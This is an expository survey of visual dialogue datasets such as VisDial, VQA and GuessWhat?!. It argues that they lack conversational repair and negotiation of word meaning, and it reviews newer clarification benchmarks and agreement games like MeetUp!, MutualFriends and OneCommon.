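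1. The rules let one player only ask and the other only answer. The answerer cannot ask what a question means, and the questioner cannot comment on an answer.
2. The pictures are easy for people to recognise, so the players rarely misunderstand each other.
3. The recorded conversations therefore contain almost no repair.
4. A program that learns from these conversations cannot learn repair, and a test built from them cannot show whether a program is capable of it.

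Schlangen and colleagues describe VisDial's task as artificial because people have to ask questions about an image, which encourages them to produce separate question-answer pairs. In their view, the pairs form a conversation only in that each covers a different aspect of the image and later questions may refer to things already mentioned. Ilinykh and colleagues call the result "uniform sequences of question-answer pairs" and say that such data cannot contain, among other things, clarification or sentences that two people build together. Schlangen adds that the pictures were easy. He assumes that the workers tried to follow the ordinary manners of conversation but never had a problem to sort out.

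VisDial's questioners could give some feedback, so the claim that they had no way to do so is too strong. They could type what they liked once an answer had arrived, and a follow-up question shows that the questioner has taken the answer in. In one conversation, the answerer mentioned a blue fence like an enclosure, and the questioner then asked whether the enclosure was inside or outside. Schlangen himself says that a fitting continuation can show understanding. The task does discourage questioners from doubting an answer or asking what it meant.

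Schlangen and his colleagues do not count the repairs in VisDial, so the third step is an inference from the first two. Indirect evidence supports it. A question that confirms something already said ("So the boy is eating toast?") can be answered from the dialogue history, and Kim, Tan and Bansal found almost no such questions in the sample they checked. Das and colleagues had expected this because they thought nobody would ask a question the conversation had already answered. In the Map Task, by contrast, questions that check what a partner has said are common enough to have their own category.

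### A chatbot that cannot recover

VisDial's creators put a chatbot online that anyone could question about a picture. Schlangen first discusses a conversation from their official video, in which the chatbot correctly answers several questions about different parts of the image. He calls this impressive as visual grounding, but observes that only the person keeps the conversation going. Little in the answers suggests that the chatbot is tracking the conversation.

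He then tried the public version himself and printed an exchange in which something went wrong and the chatbot had no way to repair it. Members of the public had posted similar exchanges on social media.

This demonstration shows that the chatbot could fail in this way, but not how often it did, because a critic chose the example. It also doesn't isolate the cause, since the chatbot was a small network that often misread pictures and had learned from conversations without repair. Either could explain a bad exchange, but only the second explains why the chatbot never asked for help.

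### How uniform is VisDial?

Das and colleagues published many statistics comparing VisDial with VQA, whose questions don't form conversations. To count topics, four annotators labelled what each question was about for 40 pictures.

| Measure | VisDial | VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions containing a pronoun | 38% | 9% |
| Answers containing a pronoun | 19% | 0.25% |
| Answers longer than two words | 37.1% | 3.8% |
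| Share of all answers covered by the 1,000 commonest | about 63% | about 83% |
| Topics in three successive questions | 2.14 | 2.53 |
| Chance that the next question changes topic | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| The same chance after shuffling the questions | 0.76 | 0.83 |

VisDial's answers vary in content, with 337,527 different ones among its 1.23 million. But this variety comes from letting people write more than a word or two, and it doesn't require conversation. In Visual7W, a dataset of separate questions with answers of about two words, the 1,000 most common answers make up 63.5% of the total, almost the same share as in VisDial.

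VisDial's questions are more alike. More of them than in VQA begin with words such as "is", "do" or "can", which invite a yes or no. The most common first word is "is" in VisDial and "what" in VQA. People who cannot see a picture naturally ask whether things are in it. Even within the rules, some answerers volunteered information. About 18% of VisDial's answers are just "yes" or "no" or begin with one, and a third of these add something the questioner had not asked for, as in "yes, 2 cats and a dog".

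Pronouns and topics are better evidence that the question-answer pairs are connected. Ten VisDial questions cover 4.55 topics on average, or roughly two questions per topic. VQA is a weak baseline for topic continuity, because its workers saw the earlier questions and were told to ask about different things. Shuffling the questions gives a fairer comparison. It raises the chance of a topic change by 0.15 in VisDial but by only 0.03 in VQA. The pronoun figures overstate the links between questions, since many pronouns refer to nothing earlier.

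Das and colleagues also tested whether order affects how well a language model predicts the text. They trained a small model to predict each question from the previous question and answer, and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. Lower values mean more predictable text. Shuffling raised the perplexity by 10% for VisDial, 4% for VQA and less than 4% for a collection of film dialogue, where the model predicted each line from the one before. When they used perplexity to guess which of two versions of a conversation was shuffled, they were right 73.3% of the time for VisDial, 61.0% for the films and 52.8% for VQA, compared with 50% by chance.

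Das and colleagues conclude that VisDial behaves like a dialogue dataset. The test does show that the questions come in a characteristic order. Das and colleagues report that people usually start with the things in the caption, then ask about their parts, the setting and the weather, and then explore the rest of the scene. But a person reading from a standard list of questions would also pass the test, without reacting to the answers. The perplexity values also fit the critics' description. They were 6.61 for VisDial, 7.83 for VQA and 82.31 for the films, so VisDial's questions are the most predictable of the three. Part of the gap to the films reflects the wider range of things film characters talk about.

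The small difference that the earlier conversation made when people ranked candidate answers also suggests that the pairs are only loosely connected.

Answers such as "I can't tell" add some variety, but they are not repair, since the answerer has understood the question perfectly well.

The criticism therefore applies much more to the form of the conversations than to their content. People said varied things in VisDial, and their questions built on one another to some extent, but they almost never had to stop and work out what the other person meant.

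### Reasons to keep the pairs

Low collection cost is a better defence of fixed pairs in VQA than in VisDial. In VQA, the people asking and answering never had to be online together. VisDial already paid two people to chat live, so letting the answerer ask something back would have cost little extra. Ilinykh and colleagues spent about $700 on 430 completed games in which both players could say anything, or about $1.63 per game. At that rate, a collection as large as VisDial would cost about $200,000, which is a lot for a university group but not for a large company.

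A better defence is that researchers can score question-answer pairs one at a time, which is difficult when either person may take the conversation anywhere. Schlangen accepts that treating dialogue as the task of producing one next utterance is a sound method, but he objects to datasets that fit this method so closely that they leave out everything else. Later benchmarks weaken the scoring defence because they score counter-questions, which the answerer puts back to the questioner. However, they use a language model as judge or as a stand-in for the user, which introduces its own errors.

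The third defence is that people use assistants this way, by asking questions and expecting answers. But one of the uses that VisDial's designers had in mind, describing scenes to people with impaired vision, also supports the critics. Testoni, Plank and Fernández (2024) point out in *RAcQUEt* that people with visual impairments may ask ambiguous questions without realising it, because they have less access to what is around them. Someone who can't see that there are three buses will ask about "the bus". Only the answerer can notice the problem, so a realistic answerer needs to be able to ask "Which one?"

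### When the partner's answer is wrong

The argument from easy pictures also needs qualifying, because people make mistakes about everyday photographs. Researchers had usually ignored the GuessWhat?! games in which the questioner picked the wrong object. Oshima, Shinagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Pointing out Human Answer Mistakes in a Goal-Oriented Visual Dialogue*, took a random 2,300 of these games, removed those with very small targets, and ended up with 365 conversations containing 431 wrong answers.

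More than half of the mistakes, 231, were in the answer to the last question. The researchers had expected mistakes to become more common as a game went on, because players tend to ask about increasingly complicated objects and relations. Answerers were also more likely to be wrong about position, colour, action and size than about other things. The questioners could not challenge these answers directly. At best they could ask another question and hope the reply would reveal the mistake.

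Oshima and colleagues built a model to point out wrong answers. It extends the GuessWhat?! oracle model with a part that decides whether a person's answer is correct. Because real mistakes are rare, they first trained it on about 131,000 successful conversations in which they had randomly switched some answers between "yes" and "no", then trained it further on the real mistakes.

The measure of success was the F-score, which combines the share of flagged answers that really were wrong with the share of wrong answers that the program flagged. A perfect score is 1. The basic model scored 0.811 on photographs it had seen in training, but only 0.482 on new ones. Telling it the type of question raised the score on new photographs to 0.527, and telling it how far the game had progressed raised it to 0.514. OpenFlamingo, a vision-language model of the time that received only instructions and a few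 examples, scored between 0.313 and 0.377.

Programs can therefore learn to identify a partner's wrong answers, although these programs did so unreliably with unfamiliar pictures. The task is also narrower than repair in conversation, because the program only labels answers as right or wrong. Oshima and colleagues present this as a way to recover after a failed game, whereas a questioner during a game would have to spot the mistake without knowing the target.

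### Questions that call for a question back

More recent benchmarks keep the VQA format but include questions that can't be answered properly without knowing what the person meant. Testoni and colleagues wrote 500 questions about COCO photographs that contain several things of the same kind, such as "What color is the bus?" for a picture with three buses. They avoided pictures in which one of the candidates stands out. There is no correct answer, so they sort each reply into one of three classes:

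- An explicit reply asks which bus the person means or describes several of them.
- An implicit reply describes one bus but identifies it ("The bus in the middle is blue"), which lets the other person notice a misunderstanding.
- A high-risk reply just says "The bus is red".

A language model, Llama 3, sorts the replies, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators. Four people answered 25 of the questions each, and 91% of their replies were explicit, with about as many counter-questions as descriptions of several objects. The best model on this measure, GPT-4o, gave explicit replies 43.3% of the time. The open models LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat gave high-risk replies more than 79% of the time. When models acknowledged the ambiguity, they described several objects and never asked a counter-question.

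The human result bears directly on the critics' argument, though it is based on only 100 replies. People in the answerer's role still asked questions back when the picture was unclear and the rules didn't prevent it, so the role itself doesn't stop people from seeking clarification. VisDial prevented this by forbidding counter-questions and by giving answerers questions that seldom needed clarification.

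Testoni and colleagues also looked at why the models didn't ask questions. Telling them to say if they needed more information produced more explicit replies from GPT-4o, but almost all were still descriptions rather than questions. When GPT-4o had to explain its reasoning step by step, it mentioned more than one possible object in 69% of cases but rarely acknowledged the ambiguity in its final answer, so it often had the relevant information and didn't use it. When models described only one object, they chose the largest or most central one about 76% of the time. A random choice would do so about half the time.

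Guessing like this can do harm. In a second set of 240 questions, the pictures show two people who differ in gender, ethnicity or disability, and the questions ask what, for example, "the assertive person" is wearing. The pictures don't show which person is meant, but the models mostly picked the one who fitted the stereotype.

### Does asking help?

RAcQUEt ends with the model's first reply, so it doesn't show whether a counter-question leads to a better answer. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, built ClearVQA to measure this. They took clear questions from existing datasets and had GPT-4 make each one unclear by replacing a description with a vague word such as "them", leaving out part of what the person wants to know, or adding a spelling mistake such as "beers" for "bears". Because they started from clear questions, they know what the imaginary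 user meant. The dataset has 17,334 training questions and 4,025 test questions, and volunteers checked the test set.

A model may ask up to three clarifying questions before it answers. GPT-4 plays the user, comparing each clarifying question with a reference question and replying only "yes" or "no". Jian and colleagues trained two versions of LLaVA to ask when a question was ambiguous and to answer directly when it was clear. The larger version scored 37.9 out of 100 when it could ask and 31.6 when it had to answer immediately. To check whether extra text alone explained the gain, they replaced the clarifying exchange with a description of the picture. The model then scored 33.3, so most of the improvement came from finding out what the user meant.

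They also mixed ambiguous questions with clear ones and recorded when each model asked for clarification.

| Model | Share of ambiguous questions it asked about | Share of its clarifying questions that were needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 33% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 71% |
| Trained LLaVA, smaller version | 43% | 94% |
| Trained LLaVA, larger version | 54% | 94% |

The two GPT models had instructions to ask for clarification when a question seemed ambiguous, but they still missed more than half of the ambiguous ones. The training helped, but even the larger LLaVA missed almost half. It did worse on 400 ambiguous questions that people had written for VQA v2, asking for clarification on only 41% of them.

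In ClearVQA, the model asks and the user answers, which reverses the usual roles but keeps them fixed. The model must guess what the user has in mind and phrase the guess as a yes/no question, such as "Are you referring to the umbrellas?" If it asked the more natural "Which ones?", the answer would probably be "no", because the question doesn't match the reference. This setup closely resembles GuessWhat?!, with a program asking and a simulated oracle answering. Jian and colleagues chose yes/no replies partly to spare users complicated explanations and partly because such replies are easier to simulate. They also report that their models rarely asked a truly new question after a wrong guess, when repair would be most useful.

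*Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) lets the model ask open questions. Its dataset, ContextClarify, has 266 questions that are clear but depend on something outside the picture, and 266 versions that need no clarification. In one example, a user asks which woman in a photograph is their mother, who is walking with relatives. The untrained model picked the woman on the right. The trained model asked which family member was with her, learned that it was the grandmother, and picked the woman on the left.

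Their system decides whether to ask separately from what to ask. Its largest version answered 34.5% of questions correctly on ClearVQA, which it had not trained on. The same model without the system scored 8.3%, and a version that always asked scored 20.5%. Most of the gain came from the first clarifying question. Even perfect decisions about when to ask would have raised the score only to 41.8%, so much of the difficulty lies in asking a useful question and using the reply.

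### Knowing when not to ask

A benchmark that rewarded only asking would encourage models to ask about everything, which would be tiresome. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes clarification as a routine, low-effort repair that people use strategically, and argues that a program should ask only when the reply would change what it does. Clark and Brennan make the similar point that people seek only as much understanding as their purpose needs.

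*AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) turned this into a benchmark with four levels. A model should answer a clear question directly, work out an obvious "this" from the picture, list the answers if there are two or three candidates, and ask which one is meant if there are many. GPT-5 wrote the 7,200 questions about COCO photographs, and two people checked each of the 3,600 in the test half. To choose the pictures, the researchers scored each object by its size and closeness to the centre, and counted how many objects stood out.

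Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, followed the intended strategy for 97% of the clear questions, 33% of those that called for a list and 0.8% of those that called for clarification. Jang and Kim found that larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also tended to pick one object and answer confidently. Small models trained on the benchmark's questions beat these larger models.

The intended strategies are partly a matter of taste. When Jang and Kim asked three people how they would respond to each of 200 questions, the majority agreed with the benchmark on 98 of the 100 questions at the two easiest levels, but on only 32 of the 50 at each of the two harder levels. This was mostly because people differed over whether to list three or four candidates or ask a clarifying question. A model could therefore lose points for a reply that many people would find reasonable.

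The newest of these studies suggests that models can ask for clarification but usually don't. In *AmbiSteer*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) tested three open models from 2025 and 2026 on ClearVQA's ambiguous questions and found that the models almost never asked by default. The researchers then tried telling the models to ask if it wasn't clear what the question referred to, and they tried activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes. They derived the pattern by comparing the activity for replies that ask with the activity for replies that simply answer. For Qwen3-VL, the instruction alone led to clarifying questions in 44% of cases, steering alone in 3%, and the two together in 92%.

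The combination also made the models ask for clarification when questions were clear. Riedler and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to predict whether a question was ambiguous, and used it to steer the model towards or away from asking. On average, this raised the share of questions that the models handled appropriately from 59% to 77%.

These results change the last step of the critics' argument. A network trained only on VisDial had no examples of repair to imitate, but *Open-domain clarification question generation without question examples* (White, Poesia and colleagues, 2021) showed that such examples aren't strictly necessary. Its program asks yes/no clarification questions by combining an image captioner with expected information gain, and it improved success in a picture-based game of twenty questions, including with human answerers. Today's models have learned from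 far more text than any picture dataset provides, and they can produce a clarifying question when prompted. They are still weak at asking without a prompt and at judging when to ask. A test made of fixed question-answer pairs can't detect this weakness, because every question in it is meant to be answered.

The new benchmarks do detect it, but they are less informative about conversation with people. RAcQUEt and AQuA score a single reply. In ClearVQA and ContextClarify the user is a program, which never gets impatient, changes its mind or misunderstands the clarifying question. Cao and colleagues expect real replies to be messier than simulated ones and call tests with human participants an important next step.

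## Why do words keep a fixed meaning in these datasets?

Suppose a VisDial questioner asks "Is there a cup on the table?" and the only candidate is a glass with a handle. The answerer types "yes" or "no", and the questioner moves on. Neither has any reason to ask whether the glass counts as a cup. Critics of these datasets say this is typical, and that the players treat each word as either fitting the picture or not, without ever settling together what it covers.

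Ilinykh and colleagues distinguish words with a static link to pictures from words whose meaning speakers negotiate as they talk. In 2019 they wrote that all the major language-and-vision datasets lacked meta-semantic interaction, by which they mean talk about what a word means or whether it fits the thing in view. They give no count of such exchanges in the older datasets, so this claim, like the one about repair, is largely an inference from how the tasks work.

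Schlangen, in *Grounding, Justification, Adaptation* (2016), explains why the omission would matter. On this account, someone who means something by a word can not only apply it to the right things but also give reasons for using it and accept a correction. Recognising the thing by sight isn't essential. Schlangen cites the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who could not reliably tell an elm from a beech but held that he meant the same by "elm" as people who could.

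Schlangen built a small chat program to try this out. It used a separate classifier for each of 933 words to score how well the word suited an object. When a user asked for the man with the book and then asked for an explanation, the program reported that one region suited "man" best, but that another suited "book" best and scored higher overall. When it picked the wrong region for "pavement", the user typed "This is not a pavement" and the program replied "Alright." It could adapt to a user's words, but it accepted the correction immediately and could not argue about what words meant. The VQA test never requires a program to explain or reconsider a word.

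### How the designs settle the words in advance

Ten people answer each question in VQA without consulting each other, and their answers form the answer key. Agrawal and colleagues collected ten answers because they knew that "white", "tan" and "off-white" might all be correct for the same question. But none of the ten could say that the answer depends on what you call white, and the scoring formula converts their differences into partial credit.

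The GuessWhat?! oracle is even more restricted, because it can answer only "yes", "no" or "not applicable". If the target is the glass with a handle and the questioner asks "Is it a cup?", the oracle can't reply "sort of". "Not applicable" covers both ambiguous questions and questions about hidden details, so the questioner can't tell which problem the oracle means.

The pictures also give little reason to discuss what a word means. Gurari and Grauman (2016), in *Visual Question*, quote a description of COCO's objects as "easily recognizable by a 4 year old". COCO's annotators had also sorted these objects into everyday categories, so when the GuessWhat?! oracle model answers "Is it a cup?", an annotator has already decided whether the object is a cup.

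Finally, the players have no later use for an agreement about what to call something. A VisDial pair discusses one photograph and stops, and a GuessWhat?! game ends with the choice of one object. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's pairs had to arrange the same twelve tangram figures six times, so a name that both accepted in the first round saved them work in the next five.

### Agreeing on what to call a fish

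People make such agreements about ordinary things too, as Brennan and Clark showed in experiments published in 1996 and summarised in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996). Two people who could not see each other had identical sets of picture cards and had to talk until both sets were in the same order. The key cards showed a shoe, a dog, a car and a fish.

In the opening rounds, the set had a single shoe, dog, car and fish, so "the fish" was enough to identify the card. In the middle rounds, the set also included other shoes, dogs, cars and fish, so players had to be more specific and say, for example, "the rainbow fish". In the closing rounds, the original set came back, and "the fish" would again have been enough.

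In two experiments, speakers kept their term from the middle rounds 46–52% of the time, although they had referred to eleven other things on average since last mentioning the card. If they had simply chosen the shortest phrase that picked out the card, they would have returned to "the fish" immediately. The true rate of reuse is probably higher, because the researchers counted only near-exact repetition and treated "the big red dog with the tongue" and "the big red dog with the tongue hanging out" as different terms. Speakers were also more likely to keep the longer term after four middle rounds than after one.

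Brennan and Clark explain this with conceptual pacts, temporary agreements between two speakers on how to name or see a particular thing. A speaker who says "the rainbow fish" is proposing a way of looking at the card, and the partner can accept or change it. If so, the choice of term should depend on the pair and not just on the speaker's habits. A third experiment tested this by giving some players a new partner for the closing rounds. Players who stayed with the same partner kept their longer terms more often than those who switched.

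Brennan offers two explanations for the effect of the partner. A familiar partner may help the speaker remember the old term, or a newcomer may show that a simpler one will do. In one game, the experienced player began describing "a fish with different colors" and the newcomer cut in with "yeah" before the description was finished. From then on, the pair said "fish". Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016) report that later research has concentrated on the disadvantages of breaking a pact and on how far pacts are specific to particular partners.

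The players agreed on which of several fitting descriptions to use, not on a new meaning for "fish". But the result suggests that speakers don't choose words by fit alone. "Fish" suited the card perfectly in the closing rounds, yet at their first opportunity speakers chose something else about half the time. A model trained on separate questions has no shared history with a partner from which to learn how such agreements affect word choice.

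Names also vary widely between strangers. In one of the experiments, people in two different conversations chose the same terms for the same common object only 10% of the time. VQA reduces this variety by having people answer with a brief phrase.

When a partner can't negotiate over wording, the other person may adopt the partner's word. Brennan and colleagues had people query a database through what looked like a computer but was run by a hidden person. When a user asked which college someone attended, the system sometimes answered with the word "school" instead. Users adopted the system's word at the next opportunity in 37% of cases with typed dialogue and 58% with speech. When the system first asked "by college, do you mean school?", the figures were 94% and 88%. Brennan cautions that this may not be the same process as a pact, since most systems could not negotiate and users probably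 knew it. Two speakers can therefore end up using the same word without having agreed on it.

### Is a utility room a laundry room?

Schlangen's group has published excerpts from games in which players do discuss what words mean. In MeetUp!, two players must find each other among photographed rooms, and one pair had to meet in a utility room. One player thought they had arrived, "if I understand utility room", and mentioned a washer and dryer. The other had been wondering too, and called the room "sorta like a laundry room". After they compared more details, the first asked whether a utility room was like a laundry room. The partner looked it up on Google, found a definition that mentioned appliances for washing, and replied "So I think so."

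This is the clearest case of players discussing what a word covers. Both were sure they could see a washing machine, but that did not tell them whether they were in the right kind of room. They got the answer from a search engine rather than inventing a meaning of their own. To finish the game, they also needed to establish that they were both using the same meaning, and they did.

Another MeetUp! pair treated "basement" as a matter of degree. One player thought they were in a basement, then wrote "maybe not though" and listed wood panelling and two doors. The partner, who also thought they might be in a basement, described a couch, a coffee table and a bar, and the two concluded that they were in different rooms. The first player then judged their own room "more basement like", and the partner agreed to come and find it. The GuessWhat?! oracle cannot answer that one thing is more basement-like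 than another.

In MatchIt, two players have to decide whether they are looking at the same photograph. One player opened with "white kitchen?" just as the other reported being in a bathroom. The first looked again and found what looked like a big bath, and the second noticed "a bit of a kitchen". When the first asked if it was really a bathroom, the second admitted it wasn't.

Both MatchIt players were sure what "bathroom" means. They changed their minds about the photograph, and each took the other's label seriously enough to look for evidence of it. Ilinykh and colleagues count this kind of revision as meta-semantic interaction, but it is a different skill from settling what "utility room" covers, so a program that passes a test of one may not be capable of the other.

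### Describing birds together

In the third game, two players see two groups of bird pictures and must write a description that is true of every bird in one group and none in the other. *From Explainability to Explanation* (Attari, Schlangen and Heckmann, 2019) gives an example in which one player noticed red-orange feet in the second group, and the other pointed out that the first group had light feathers and the second dark ones. The first player preferred this to their own idea, but the final answer mentioned both the feet and the feathers.

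Here the players negotiate which features matter. The words "light" and "feet" keep their ordinary meanings, so the example is better evidence of people building a description together than of people discussing what a word means.

Attari and colleagues also report how often players engaged with each other, counting a discussion as active if the players rehearsed or assembled parts of the answer before submitting it. About 71% of the bird discussions were active, and in 68% of those, one player responded to a proposal with a different one. Outright rejection was rare, at 8%. Pairs gave correct descriptions 92.5% of the time and people working alone 85%, but with forty answers in each condition, the difference is only three answers.

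The same paper includes two other tasks with the same rules: players could say anything and had to agree on the answer. One was a very easy reading exercise ("Where is the football?"), and the other was a hard puzzle about patterns of coloured blocks. In both tasks, more than 60% of the discussions were passive. Attari and colleagues suspect that the reading task was too easy to need discussion and that people gave up on the blocks. So letting players talk freely and requiring them to agree doesn't guarantee that they will discuss anything. If a version of VisDial allowed counter-questions but kept its easy photographs, players might still say little about what words mean.

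The room excerpts show that people do discuss words in these games, but not how often, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

### A tutor with a dictionary

If unequal roles were enough to fix the meaning of words, meanings should be most fixed in a game with a teacher and a pupil. *The BURCHAK corpus* (Yu, Eshghi and colleagues, 2017) records such a game. A tutor and a learner chatted about nine objects, one at a time, which came in three shapes and three colours. The learner had to learn the names of the colours and shapes in a made-up language, in which "sako" meant red, "suzuli" green and "burchak" square. Only the tutor had a picture dictionary, and neither could use the normal English words for colours and shapes.

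Forty people produced 177 conversations averaging about 14 turns each. To make typing more like speech, the chat window showed each letter as it was typed, faded messages after a second and did not allow deletion. In one exchange, the tutor was typing that the object was a "sako burchak" when the learner interrupted with "suzuli?" The tutor answered "no, it's sako", and the learner accepted this. With later objects, learners began to guess first, and the tutor confirmed or corrected their guesses.

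Much of the conversation in BURCHAK is about words. When Yu and colleagues classified what the players said, they needed one category for explaining what kind of property a word names, as in "this is for color not shape", and another for checking that a partner had understood. The players differ in what they know, so unequal roles don't by themselves keep word meanings out of the conversation. But both BURCHAK players may type anything, while VisDial and GuessWhat?! allow neither player that freedom.

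But only the learner is unsure what the words mean. The dictionary fixes their meanings, so a learner who thought "sako" should also cover orange would be wrong. The players looking for a utility room, by contrast, had to work out together how to apply a phrase that neither was sure of.

The meanings became even more fixed when Yu and colleagues used the conversations to train programs. Before building a simulated tutor from them, they removed passages in which they thought players had misunderstood the task. In one, a tutor hinted that the colour word resembled the name of a Japanese rice wine but ended in "o", and the learner tried "sake?" and then got "sako". The hint was inventive, but it taught the word's spelling and not the colour it named.

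In an earlier paper, *Training an adaptive dialogue policy for interactive learning* (2016), Yu, Eshghi and Lemon used a hand-written tutor program that they describe as truthful, helpful and omniscient. Their learning program asked for the name of a colour or shape when its confidence was below 0.5, checked its guess ("is this red?") between 0.5 and 0.9, and stated the answer above that. VQA does not train this useful behaviour. But because the tutor was always right, the program had no need to learn when to question a label.

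### Are everyday words stable enough?

None of this would matter much if everyone already agreed on everyday words, and to a large extent they do. Gurari and Grauman examined 459,861 VQA questions with ten answers each. In about 53% of cases, nine or all ten people gave the same answer. For questions about photographs, agreement depended on the kind of answer:

| Kind of answer | Share of questions | All ten agree | Nine of ten agree |
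|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 38% | 54% | 20% |
| Number | 12% | 35% | 14% |
| Anything else | 50% | 22% | 13% |

These figures understate the agreement, because Gurari and Grauman compared answers by exact spelling after removing differences such as capital letters. Agrawal and colleagues point out that even people who are confident in their answers may use different words, such as "happy" and "joyful". For 95% of the questions about photographs, at least three people gave the same answer.

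Some disagreement also has nothing to do with what words mean. At least nine people agreed on 79% of counting questions about clip-art scenes, but on only 49% of those about photographs. Gurari and Grauman suggest that objects are easier to count in simpler pictures. A fixed meaning of "cup" is a reasonable simplification for testing whether a program can count cups.

A fixed answer key is also justified, but a dataset can have one and still let participants discuss what words mean. In MeetUp!, a meeting succeeds only if the room's label matches the type the players were told to find, and discussing "utility room" doesn't change that label. But the key checks only the outcome, so a pair that guessed correctly without discussing the phrase would score the same as the pair that looked it up.

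### What ten answers preserve

VQA's designers could reply that their dataset preserves people's disagreements, since anyone can study all ten answers to each question. *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari, 2019) examines 15,034 questions from VQA v2 whose ten answers were not identical, and 29,921 from VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions that blind people recorded on their phones. Five workers looked at each question with its answers and ticked every reason for the disagreement that applied, from a list of nine.

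The researchers counted a reason for differing answers if at least two of the five workers chose it. They found ambiguity in 81.3% of the questions, where the question and picture together allowed more than one reasonable interpretation. When asked where some baby elephants were, for example, people answered "right", "on the grass" and "next to mom". Answers differed in level of detail, such as "plane" and "Boeing", for 72.9% of the questions, and included synonyms, such as "round" and "circular", for 68.3%. Only 1.1% involved careless answers to simple questions.

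These shares cover only the questions on which people's answers differed, and most of those questions had several reasons at once, usually three. Two votes out of five is also a low threshold, and the workers were judging other people's answers afterward. Even so, the most common reasons concern how people understood a question and which word they chose, and two people in conversation could sort these out with a short exchange.

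The pattern of disagreement was much the same in both collections. VQA's questions came from people trying to stump a robot, and some were ambiguous on purpose. Blind people asking about their surroundings had no such motive, yet ambiguity was still the most common reason their questions got different answers, often because someone asked "What is this?" about a picture of several things. VQA's instructions therefore do not fully explain this kind of disagreement.

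The ten answers show where people differ but not why, so Bhattacharya and colleagues had to hire more workers to find out. The answers also don't show whether the person who wrote "plane" would have accepted "Boeing", or what the people who gave those two answers would have said to each other.

Gurari and Grauman trained a program to predict when people would disagree about a question, so that a service could collect extra answers only for those questions. They present this as an alternative to services such as Be My Eyes, which let someone clear up an ambiguous question by talking to a sighted helper. Their method costs less than a continuing conversation, but a user who receives "white", "tan" and "off-white" cannot ask anyone about the difference.

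## Do games with equal roles test more?

When a dataset records that people chose different words, only those people can settle what they mean. Schlangen proposed a family of tasks, called agreement games, that give people a reason to do so. Each game has two players and a neutral third party called Nature, which in practice is the researcher's software. Nature asks a question and hands out the information needed to answer it, sometimes splitting it between the players. The players may send each other any messages they like. The game ends when one player explicitly proposes an answer and the other explicitly accepts it. If the information includes pictures, Schlangen calls the task a grounded agreement game.

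The rule about how the game ends matters most. People normally check their understanding only as far as their purpose requires. An agreement game makes mutual understanding part of the purpose, so players have a reason to check more. Accepting an answer also means accepting an interpretation of the information behind it, so two players who agree that they are in the same utility room have also agreed on what their photographs show.

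Under this definition, the players can know different things. Either may say anything, so neither is fixed as questioner or answerer, and both must agree to end the game. The bird-description game fits the definition exactly, since one player types a proposed answer and the other types a command to agree. The four games below relax it by having each player submit a choice separately. A player can then finish without knowing what the partner has chosen, so whether they agree depends on their earlier conversation.

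### A friend in common

MutualFriends is older than Schlangen's definition and uses no pictures, but it has the same basic structure. In *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017), He, Balakrishnan and colleagues gave each player a private list of five to twelve imaginary friends, with details such as school, employer and hobby. Exactly one friend appeared on both lists. The players had five minutes to chat and succeeded when both selected that friend. They could try again after a wrong choice, but only once every ten seconds, which discouraged guessing.

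In MutualFriends, about 30% of the messages volunteered information, 18% asked a question and 7% answered one. Selections and greetings made up much of the rest. In VisDial, half of the messages are questions and half are answers. Many MutualFriends messages also served more than one purpose. For example, a player who asked "do you have anyone who went to columbia?" was also hinting at having such a friend. Players corrected their own mistakes, and about 30% of messages involved crosstalk, in which the two players typed without taking turns.

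He and colleagues also had programs play with people, who didn't know whether their partner was a program. One program followed hand-written rules. Another, DynoNet, was a neural network that kept a record of the friends and details mentioned so far. The players rated their partners' cooperation from 1 to 5. Other people then read and rated the finished conversations as overhearers, people who follow a conversation but can't take part in it.

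| Partner | Games won with a person | Cooperation, rated by the partner | Cooperation, rated by overhearers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 89% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Rule-based program | 88% | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| DynoNet | 87% | 3.8 | 3.9 |

The success rates are almost identical, but the people who played with the rule-based program liked it much less. They mainly complained that it wasn't "listening" or "understanding". The program succeeded by mentioning many friends' details until one matched. Overhearers barely noticed the difference, and He and colleagues suggest that the overhearers paid more attention to language style than to what the players were trying to do.

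A pair can also win after saying something false. In one game DynoNet wrongly told its human partner that one of its morning friends liked the outdoors, and the two still found the right friend. DynoNet won 96% of games when it played with a copy of itself, while pairs of people won 82% and usually failed because someone left. But DynoNet had only 0.25 successes per selection, compared with 0.38 for people. The maximum is 0.5, because each win needs a correct selection from each player. DynoNet made up for weaker conversation with extra tries.

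### Seven grey dots

Players of MutualFriends have little need to negotiate what words mean, because a friend either went to Columbia or didn't. *A Natural Language Corpus of Common Grounding under Continuous and Partially-Observable Context* (Udagawa and Aizawa, 2019) introduces OneCommon, which was designed to remove that certainty. Each player sees seven dots of various sizes and shades of grey. The two views come from slightly different positions on the same plane, so they have only four, five or six dots in common. The players take turns chatting, then each selects one dot. They get one attempt and win if they select the same dot.

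The game needs partial overlap because players who saw all the same dots could win every time by selecting the darkest one. When the views partly overlap, the darkest dot in one may be missing from the other. Players choosing at random without talking would pick the same dot in 8% of games with four shared dots (4 ÷ 49) and 12% of games with six. People won 66% of games with four shared dots, 77% with five and 87% with six.

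OneCommon messages averaged about twelve words, compared with five in MutualFriends. Players also hedged far more. Words such as "slightly" and "somewhat" appeared 9.4 times per 100 messages in OneCommon and 0.01 times in MutualFriends, and words such as "maybe" appeared 5.8 times compared with 0.6. "Black" often meant the darkest dot in view, even if that dot was dark grey. "A triangle" meant three dots that looked like a typical triangle, although any three dots not in a line form one. The meaning of these words depends on the other dots in view, which the partner may not see. In the game that Udagawa and Aizawa reproduce, one player described three dots in a line, the partner replied "I don't see that" and described a different pair, and the first player checked whether the larger of those two was slightly to the left. A VisDial answerer or a GuessWhat?! oracle could not make any of these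 moves under the rules.

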